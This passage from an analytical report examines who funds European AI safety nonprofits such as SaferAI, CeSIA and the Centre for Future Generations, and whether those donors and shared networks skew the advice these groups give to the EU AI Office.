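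Some charities also hide the donor by design. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which supports the Centre for Future Generations, manages donor-advised funds, accounts where people put money for charity and recommend who should receive it. The recipient's website names the foundation, but the donor could live in the United States or Europe.

### The grants on record

The 2024 figures for Tallinn's grants come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Like the 2025 figures, they are recommended amounts, which can still change before the fund pays. The Future Society is in the table for comparison.

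| Recipient | Source of the money | Year | Amount | American donor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 | $95,000 | No, but American-run |
| SaferAI | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $311,000, including $111,000 in matching money | No, but American-run |
| SaferAI | Manifund (Adam Gleave's budget) | About 2025 | About $100,000 | Probably |
| SaferAI | Other institutions and private donors | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unknown |
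| CeSIA | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 | $48,000 | No, but American-run |
| CeSIA | German, British and Swedish funders, among others | By late 2024 | Not stated | Mixed |
| Pour Demain | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 | $70,000 | No, but American-run |
| Centre for Future Generations | Dreamery and Tanka foundations | First five years | Not stated | No for Dreamery |
| Centre for Future Generations | ACX Grants | 2025 | $30,000 | Probably |
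| The Future Society | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 | $97,000 | No, but American-run |
| The Future Society | Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $336,000 | No, but American-run |

SaferAI, Pour Demain and CeSIA together received $213,000 in the 2024 round, about 1% of the $19 million that the fund recommended.

SaferAI could count on only $200,000 of its 2025 grant. Tallinn pays the other $111,000 only to match outside donations, at a rate that varies between recipients. To collect the full amount, SaferAI has to raise $37,000 if he gives three dollars for each outside dollar, or $222,000 if he gives 50 cents. The Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced these matching pledges partly to make the groups it supports less dependent on a single donor.

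The Manifund money came from Adam Gleave, a regrantor. Regrantors award grants at their own discretion from a budget that a donor or platform gives them. Gleave had about $125,000 left and gave SaferAI most of it. He wrote on Manifund that he would in principle have been excited to fund at least $300,000, and SaferAI's leaders thought they could use more than €2 million. He hadn't searched widely for alternatives and didn't present SaferAI as the best use of the money. The grant counts as "probably" American because Manifund is an American charity, but the money in a regrantor's budget originally comes from someone else.

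SaferAI told Gleave that "for various reasons" it could not publish a detailed list of its funders. It said they were several institutions and private donors from the wider AI safety field, and that it might be able to share more privately. This can be innocent, since some donors ask for anonymity to avoid a flood of requests. But SaferAI rates companies partly on how openly they describe their risk management, so it would be in a better position if it published at least the countries and rough sizes of its main grants.

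### The Centre for Future Generations and its reserves

The Centre for Future Generations is a Dutch charity, so it has to publish basic accounts. They show that its spending has grown faster than its income.

| Year | Income | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €2.66 million | €1.96 million | €0.70 million surplus |
| 2024 | €3.73 million | €4.80 million | €1.07 million deficit |
| 2025 | €5.42 million | €7.12 million | €1.71 million deficit |

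The first two rows come from a form by the Centre for Future Generations (2024), and the last comes from the same form for 2025, *Standard form publication requirement*. The Centre's annual report gives 2025 figures of €7.28 million spent and €5.58 million received, each about €160,000 higher than on the form. The Centre also has a separate Belgian association for its Brussels office, so the annual report may include money that never passed through the Dutch foundation.

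The Centre planned the 2025 deficit and covered it with reserves built up from earlier core funding (money an organisation may spend as it sees fit). It can't do this again at the same scale. Its continuity reserve fell from €2.8 million to €464,976 during 2025, a bigger drop than the deficit alone would explain. At the 2025 rate of spending, the remaining reserve would last a little over three weeks.

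The board's stated reason for the move to Arq was the speed of the AI field, and that may well be the whole explanation. But the move also took the AI team's costs out of the Centre's budget when the Centre had to raise more money or spend less.

The charity filing omits donor names, which the Centre for Future Generations publishes on its website in *Funding principles*. Two foundations, Dreamery (part of Schuurman's philanthropy) and Tanka, provided seed money to cover baseline costs for the Centre's first five years. The Centre's first governance plan ran from 2021 to 2025, so if the five years began in 2021, that money is at or near its end. The Powoki Foundation also gives general support.

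The newer donors to the Centre look more American. Seven funders support particular programmes, and four of them are based in the US or run from there:

- the Silicon Valley Community Foundation
- DAFgiving360, which passes on money from a climate fund
- the American branch of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity
- ACX Grants, a programme started by the American blogger Scott Alexander

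The other three are the British agency ARIA, the foundation Long Term for Planet and People, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which the Centre describes as "transatlantic". Some of this money pays for work unrelated to AI, such as an ARIA-funded project on how to govern attempts to cool the planet.

### Is there enough European money?

CeSIA has relied on European funders more visibly than SaferAI has. In *Announcing CeSIA*, its staff thanked Effektiv Spenden (a German donation platform), Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and "a recently established Swedish foundation". Some of the money was for general use and some for particular projects.

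The unnamed Swedish donor could be Stiftelsen Astralis, the Swedish sister of the British Astralis Foundation. Astralis funds AI governance in Europe and was new at the time. This is only a guess, and other Swedish foundations would fit the description. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors in several countries and takes no money from governments, major AI companies or those companies' employees.

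Funders based in Europe may distribute American money. Longview is based in London, but it mostly advises rich donors on where to give, and any of them could be American. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which a former BlackRock portfolio manager founded in 2023, also gets its money from several donors.

Manifund has collected rough estimates of what 13 funders will give to AI safety worldwide in 2026. They add up to about $1.85 billion, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $1 billion, and most of its money comes from Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The three large funders based in Europe account for about $400 million together, with $200 million from Longview and up to $100 million each from Astralis and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic.

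One percent of that $400 million would fund more than 60 posts for a year at CeSIA's 2024 rate of about $60,000 each, so access to European money is a bigger problem than the amount available. None of the three takes general applications. Astralis accepts no unsolicited requests, and Macroscopic does not reply to most proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund accept applications from anyone. A new French nonprofit without contacts can therefore apply for Tallinn's money, but it has to wait for the European funders to notice it.

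One apparent alternative is the European AI & Society Fund, which supports European civil society groups that work on AI. Its money isn't entirely European either. *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* lists among the fund's partners an initiative of the Omidyar Group, the philanthropic network of eBay's American founder. The fund also has different priorities. According to its 2025 annual report, it supported 60 organisations that year, and more than half of them work on social and environmental justice. SaferAI could argue that AI-assisted cyberattacks harm poor people too, but it would be competing with groups that represent them directly.

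Public money has paid for some of the work. Erasmus+, the EU's programme for education and exchanges, has funded some of the ML4Good bootcamps. It suits teaching but would be hard to use for reviewing a draft of the Code of Practice. SaferAI and CeSIA have contracts with the AI Office, and SaferAI had a small British one. ARIA, a national research agency, has funded climate work at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The centre doesn't accept "primary funding" from governments or corporations, which allows a project grant like ARIA's but prevents a state from paying most of its bills.

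### Why don't contracts replace core funding?

A contract pays for a particular piece of work, and public clients usually pay after they accept the work. The nonprofit has to pay its staff until then.

Suppose a small group assigns two people to a one-year contract worth €120,000, and the client pays the first half at the end of the eighth month, after accepting an interim report. At CeSIA's 2024 rate of about €55,000 per post, the two people cost roughly €9,200 a month, so the group spends about €73,000 before it receives anything. It needs that amount in the bank when it starts, which is more than CeSIA got from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024. An advance payment would help, and some public contracts include one.

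The two posts cost €110,000 over the year, so the contract leaves €10,000 for everything else, which is probably too little. At the Centre for Future Generations, direct project costs were just under half of spending in 2025, and core costs such as management, accounting, communications and the office were a similar share. A smaller group can run more cheaply, but someone still has to prepare the next bid and do the accounts.

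A grant for a fixed project can have the same problem even when the donor pays in advance. ACX Grants gave the Centre for Future Generations $30,000 to update its AI scenarios and build a dashboard around them. After fees and currency exchange, the Centre received €25,613. It spent €25,034.62 of this on 85% of one analyst's salary costs from January to April 2026, and the rest on expenses such as software and train tickets. The project went €18.39 over budget, which the Centre covered from core funds.

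The donor got good value, since the project led to a report on 20 policy options that the team had tested against five scenarios. But the published budget has no line for rent, management or accounting. If every donor paid this way, the Centre could not pay the people who run it.

Core funding also pays for work that nobody commissions in advance, such as commenting on the first draft of the Code of Practice within two weeks. A group with core funding could take an engineer off another task to reply in time, while one funded by contracts would have had to delay a client's report. Standards work is even harder to fund through contracts, because it takes years of meetings and the AI Office doesn't appoint the experts.

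Core grants are less secure than they sound, though. CeSIA and Pour Demain were on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 list but not its 2025 list, which does include SaferAI. In 2024, a group of three evaluators called the Freedom Track recommended nothing for SaferAI. In 2025, with at least two of the same three evaluators, the group recommended $307,000 of SaferAI's $311,000, while the six evaluators in the fund's main track recommended nothing.

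The fund can withdraw a recommendation even after publishing it. In October 2026, it withdrew one three days after announcing it, because of the recipient's public statements.

CeSIA's work for the AI Office runs from 2026 to 2028, according to Segerie. That is longer than any single grant from the fund, and it gives engineers some reason to believe their jobs will exist next year. A group like CeSIA would probably do best to pay its evaluators from contracts and use core grants for management, consultations and the months before a client pays.

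Raising money for one campaign can be harder still. In December 2025, CeSIA asked for at least $150,000 on Manifund to turn its call for AI red lines, which Nobel laureates had endorsed, into diplomatic work. With 30 days left, it had raised nothing, according to CeSIA's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines* (2025). Manifund returns all pledges if a project misses its minimum, so CeSIA would receive nothing if it raised only $100,000.

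### How far does each group depend on American donors?

SaferAI depends heavily on American-run funding, but the records don't show that most of its money comes from Americans. Its grants with published amounts total about $506,000, of which about $406,000 came from Tallinn. The remaining $100,000, about a fifth of the total, is probably American.

The published grants leave a large part of SaferAI's budget unexplained. It had at least six people in autumn 2025. If each cost $75,000 a year (a guess, somewhat above CeSIA's rate), two years of wages would come to $900,000. The grants would cover 56% of this, or 44% without the matching money, so contracts and undisclosed donors must have paid for much of the rest. Some of those donors may well be American, since so much of the world's AI safety money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna.

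The claim is weakest for CeSIA. Most of the funders it has named are based in Europe, and Tallinn's $48,000 was between a tenth and a seventh of its first-year budget, depending on whether that budget included the $150,000 CeSIA had already raised. The clearest American contribution is Open Philanthropy's grant to ML4Good, but ML4Good is no longer meant to be part of CeSIA. American donors may still be giving to CeSIA through Longview or the pooled funds, but if they all stopped, CeSIA would probably have to shrink rather than close.

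The Centre for Future Generations started with money from a Dutch co-founder's foundation. It may become more dependent on American donors as that money runs out, because most of its newer programme funders are based in the US. How much more is hard to estimate without knowing what each funder gives. A $30,000 grant is less than 1% of the centre's 2025 income, but a donor-advised fund could be giving far more.

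Arq is too new to have accounts for a full year of running the AI programme. Its funding could be more American than the Centre's, because the Dreamery and Tanka money was for the Centre's own baseline costs, while the donors who paid specifically for AI work would have had the most reason to follow the team. That is a guess about their motives, and Arq may have found different donors.

Tallinn's $70,000 grant to Pour Demain would pay for roughly one post for a year at CeSIA's rate. It went to the wider organisation, not specifically to the Brussels team. One grant of this size doesn't make a group with five European staff dependent on Tallinn, let alone on American funders.

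## Do their funders and networks skew their advice?

Jaan Tallinn and most of the other AI safety donors fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* (2026), Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, writes that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit move in the same circles and have links to effective altruism, and that the movement's focus on catastrophe increasingly influences the Office. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and compare causes to decide where both should go. Many of them rank the dangers of AI near the top, partly because a catastrophe could affect everyone who might live in the future.

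Funders and networks can skew advice even if nobody is corrupt. A few donors who fear an AI catastrophe pay for the groups that model the risk of one, and people from the same courses and conferences work in the unit that buys the models. If they all treat biological weapons as urgent and discrimination as a side issue, they may be sincere, and there may be nobody involved who disagrees.

This criticism combines four claims, and each needs different evidence.

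| Claim | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Donors choose the groups' positions | Positions that change after a grant, or grants with conditions about what to say |
| Donors choose which groups exist | Groups with other views that can't find money |
| Shared networks narrow the range of experts | The same organisations and former colleagues on many contracts and panels |
| Catastrophic risk displaces discrimination and other rights issues | Money, staff or legal duties that move from one to the other |

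### Do donors choose the positions?

There is no public evidence that SaferAI, CeSIA or Pour Demain changed a position to please a donor. SaferAI and CeSIA evidently held their main views before they received their earliest grants with published amounts, which date from 2024. SaferAI started in 2023, and CeSIA's founders were teaching AI safety before they opened the centre. This argument is weaker for SaferAI, because it doesn't name most of its donors.

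A donor can also affect what a group chooses not to say. The Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant over the recipient's public statements. None of these nonprofits is known to have been that recipient, but a director who heard about the case might hesitate to publish something that would annoy a donor, and outsiders would not know what she had held back.

### Do donors choose which groups exist?

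This claim is much harder to dismiss. Suppose 100 researchers understand AI well enough to advise the EU, and 20 of them think loss of control is a serious risk (the numbers are invented). If a donor funds ten new groups and picks all their founders from those 20, each group will honestly tell the AI Office that the risk is serious. The Office will hear the same view from ten organisations, although 80 of the 100 researchers don't share it.

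Funding probably skews who gives the advice, since the large European AI safety funders mostly don't take open applications. Machine-learning engineers who think catastrophic risks are exaggerated are the most likely to be missing. They can work for companies or universities, but few donors would pay them to answer consultations in Brussels.

Rights groups also have donors. The European AI & Society Fund's *Strategic actions for philanthropy and civil society* describes planned grants for digital-rights and social-justice groups that want to test the AI Act's new accountability mechanisms. This funding gives the Office a second source of advice, but few of these groups can check a model evaluation, and people who disagree with both camps are still left out.

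### How many contracts go to the same network?

At least two suppliers, FAR.AI and the evaluation company EquiStamp, work on the same two of the six lots in the AI Office's 2025 tender for technical help. On the CBRN contract, FAR.AI and SaferAI work with the biosecurity group SecureBio and with subcontractors that include GovAI and EquiStamp, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). On the harmful manipulation contract, CeSIA works with EquiStamp, and FAR.AI is a subcontractor.

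Some of the people and groups in this field also have links to the funders. The leader of GovAI's team on national security risks used to work at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), according to GovAI's *Luca Righetti*. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, said in a FAR.AI talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, that the small AI safety groups around Berkeley tend to have some formal or informal connection to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or both. He thought FAR.AI also had Open Philanthropy money. The Scientific Panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, used to run the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn co-founded.

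Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, awarded SaferAI its Manifund grant. According to Manifund, he declared no conflict of interest and described his contact with SaferAI's founder as occasional chats at conferences. Nothing suggests that this was wrong when he wrote it. But by February 2026 FAR.AI was leading a Commission contract with SaferAI as a partner, a relationship his earlier declaration doesn't cover.

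Other evidence points the other way. Technopolis Group's partners on the sociotechnical risks contract include Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit that examines algorithms for bias, and the Dutch research institute TNO. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Delescluse, who heads the safety unit, came to the job with two decades of experience in digital policy. The Advisory Forum's non-commercial co-chair comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group.

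One would also expect overlap in a field this small. The British government awarded SaferAI its 2025 contract without competition for "technical reasons" and received one bid, according to Find a Tender, the government's procurement site. Officials looking for someone with experience of AI risk models have few candidates, and most of those candidates know each other.

The claim about the Office's own staff is the hardest to assess. A "link" could mean a senior job at an effective altruist organisation or attending one weekend conference at age 22. The Commission doesn't publish such affiliations, and knowing them wouldn't help much in assessing someone's judgement. For example, a security engineer in the unit would probably worry about AI-assisted hacking regardless of her views on future generations.

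The Office could reduce the problem at little expense by inviting sceptics to its risk modelling workshops. A police investigator or an insurer who has handled hundreds of ransomware cases would be useful there, even without an opinion on superintelligence.

### Does catastrophic risk push out discrimination?

The Code of Practice is the critics' best example. Its list of four compulsory risks leaves out discrimination. Companies have to consider fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but they largely decide which ones qualify. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, which defends freedom of expression, objected to a similar arrangement in the third draft, telling Corporate Europe Observatory that it would leave model providers to decide which of these risks were foreseeable.

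As safety groups often reply, the AI Act itself requires the Office to deal with systemic risks. But the Act's definition covers harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and security, so the requirement doesn't explain why discrimination is missing from the list.

The reply is also slightly circular, because safety campaigners helped shape the law. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn and Elon Musk have both funded, influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act, according to NEWS.am's summary of a Politico article written during the negotiations. Some people already feared that the institute's concern with unlikely threats would distract from more pressing ones. People worried about catastrophic risk also hoped for extra restrictions on models above a threshold of computing power, according to the blog post *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act*. The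 final law contains such a threshold.

None of this shows that safety groups got discrimination removed from the compulsory list. Google and Microsoft lobbied for the change, and there is no sign that CeSIA, SaferAI or Pour Demain asked for it.

The budget for the Commission's 2025 tender is better evidence for the critics. The Commission budgeted €5.6 million for the three lots on CBRN risks, cyberattacks and loss of control, and €1.2 million for the lot on sociotechnical risks, which has to cover bias, discrimination, threats to free speech and several other subjects. CBRN tests may well cost more, since they require rare experts and secure facilities. Still, a rights group could fairly ask why discrimination doesn't have its own lot.

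The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires all five lots on particular risks to produce thresholds, so the tasks are at least similar, although their scope varies. If Technopolis and its partners produce a good threshold for discrimination, the Office will be able to enforce a standard that it lacks today. Uuk reports that the Office has also separately drafted a template, with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, for the rights assessments that certain users of high-risk AI must carry out from December 2027. It is accepting comments on the template until 15 January 2027.

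The biggest recent setback for rights groups was the digital omnibus, which delayed the high-risk rules. The European AI & Society Fund's *EAISF Funders Briefing on EU Deregulation* (2026) attributes the package to the push for competitiveness, American hostility to regulation and intense lobbying by technology companies. The fund supports rights groups, so it would have every reason to blame AI safety groups if it thought they were responsible. CeSIA also opposed the delay, and much of SaferAI's standards work is on a risk management standard that covers fundamental rights.

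The two camps therefore agree on much. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission's friendliness to business disproportionately benefited large technology companies, a criticism van der Geest could also have made. But they make fewer joint demands than one might expect. In his summary of the November 2026 letter to EU leaders, Uuk names no rights group among the signatories. Asking to restore discrimination to the compulsory list would have been an easy way to win rights groups over.

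Company lobbying is also far larger. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power. That is about five times what the Centre for Future Generations spent that year on all its subjects. The companies' total covers all technology law, so the amount for AI alone must be smaller. The comparison is good evidence that a handful of nonprofits doesn't run EU policy, but it doesn't make their advice any more accurate.

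### Campaigning while under contract

CeSIA signed the November letter while it was working for the AI Office on harmful manipulation. Besides sanctions, the letter asked for more capacity to verify companies' claims, and the Commission already pays CeSIA for work of this kind. The request may still be right, but EU leaders should know about the contract when they read the letter.

SaferAI has a similar problem because it argues for stricter risk management while helping to produce the risk models and thresholds for CBRN risks. Small biases matter in a risk model because they multiply. If a modeller who wants strict rules sets each of five factors 20% above the most reasonable value, the estimate of harm will be about two and a half times too high. If a consultant with AI companies as clients sets each factor 20% too low, the estimate will be about a third of what it should be. Neither would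 have to be dishonest, since each factor would still look plausible.

Outsiders may be unable to catch such errors, because the tender requires new evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission. Keeping them private makes sense, since companies could train their models to pass a published test, but it means the Office has to organise its own second opinion. It could give the risk model to a reviewer inclined to disagree, and ask SaferAI to explain every factor on which the two differ by more than 20%.

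Under the EU's Financial Regulation, the Commission should reject a bidder whose conflicting interests could affect its independence or objectivity. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl used this rule in a complaint about the consultants who supported the drafting of the Code. One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while it held the contract. Another, the think tank CEPS, had all the big technology companies among its corporate members, who paid €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

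Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, and that the Commission has wide discretion. The same has to apply to nonprofits. Wanting strict rules is also different from having a client who wants weak ones, because CeSIA doesn't earn more when a company is fined.

But the Commission has sometimes acted on appearances alone. It ended a consultancy's contract for a study of merger policy because the outcome might look biased, according to the European Ombudsman (2023). In 2020 the Ombudsman also criticised it for not being vigilant enough before it hired the asset manager BlackRock to study bank supervision, according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*. A company facing a fine based on CeSIA's tests could cite both cases, along with the November letter.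 CeSIA would make the Office's position easier to defend if it stopped calling for sanctions until its contract ends in 2028, or at least kept the people who design the tests out of its campaigns.

SaferAI's advice to leading AI companies could cause more legal trouble than its campaigning. If the Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate a model under Article 92 of the AI Act, they must be independent of any AI provider. Building risk models under a general support contract is not such an appointment, but if the Office wanted to appoint SaferAI's staff, it would have to ask which companies they have advised and what they were paid.

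The AI Office's roughly 40 new posts are for contract staff, who are employed under the EU's Conditions of Employment of Other Servants (EU AI Office, 2026). These rules require recruits to declare their interests before they start and bar them from handling any matter in which a personal interest could impair their independence. A belief that AI is dangerous doesn't count as such an interest, and it would be odd if a safety unit had to exclude everyone who held it.

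Industry ties produce conflicts of interest at a higher level. In June 2026, Transparency International EU and three other groups asked the Commission to revoke the appointment of its AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who chairs the supervisory board of Siemens (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov 2026, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission*). The EU Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the appointment on 10 September (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*).

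### Donors who own shares in AI companies

American critics accuse effective altruism of opposite biases. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, says groups tied to the movement are part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies.

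Both could be partly right. Holden Karnofsky, a leading advocate of effective altruism and a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Tallinn has invested in Anthropic. A donor with a stake in Anthropic might prefer rules that are strict in general but easy for the company to meet.

SaferAI's ratings offer a rough test of whether funders skew advice. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have both received money from Jaan Tallinn, and both rank Anthropic first. Because they share a funder, their agreement is slightly weaker evidence that the ranking is right.

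Other details don't fit the suspicion that funding skews ratings. SaferAI still rated Anthropic "weak", and the Future of Life Institute put xAI near the bottom, although the company's owner, Musk, had been the institute's most prominent backer. Raters could still help readers by disclosing, next to each score, any shares their donors hold in that company.

### What the groups disclose

The Centre for Future Generations is the most open of these nonprofits about its funding. It names its funders and limits government and corporate money, and it says in its annual report that it takes nothing from political parties. CeSIA has named most of its main funders, while SaferAI keeps most of its own private. Few of these nonprofits seem to have detailed public conflict-of-interest policies.

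The EU's Transparency Register requires more disclosure about funding than some of the groups provide voluntarily. Non-commercial organisations that register must name every donor who gives more than €10,000 and more than 10% of their budget, and say how much each gave. Commissioners and Commission managers are normally supposed to meet only registered lobbyists, including think tanks and nonprofits.

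The 10% rule works best for small groups. Tallinn's 2024 grant to CeSIA was around the limit. A donor could have given the Centre for Future Generations €500,000 in 2025 without reaching 10% of the centre's income. For SaferAI, the rule would probably reveal two or three of the largest donors, which is most of what a reader of its ratings would want to know.

The standards committee JTC 21 doesn't disclose its experts' employers or those employers' donors. The European Ombudsman (2026) has closed her inquiry into the transparency of AI standards without finding maladministration, so pressure from her office will probably ease. SaferAI's experts can still disclose this information voluntarily, which would strengthen their case when they ask who pays the committee's other experts.
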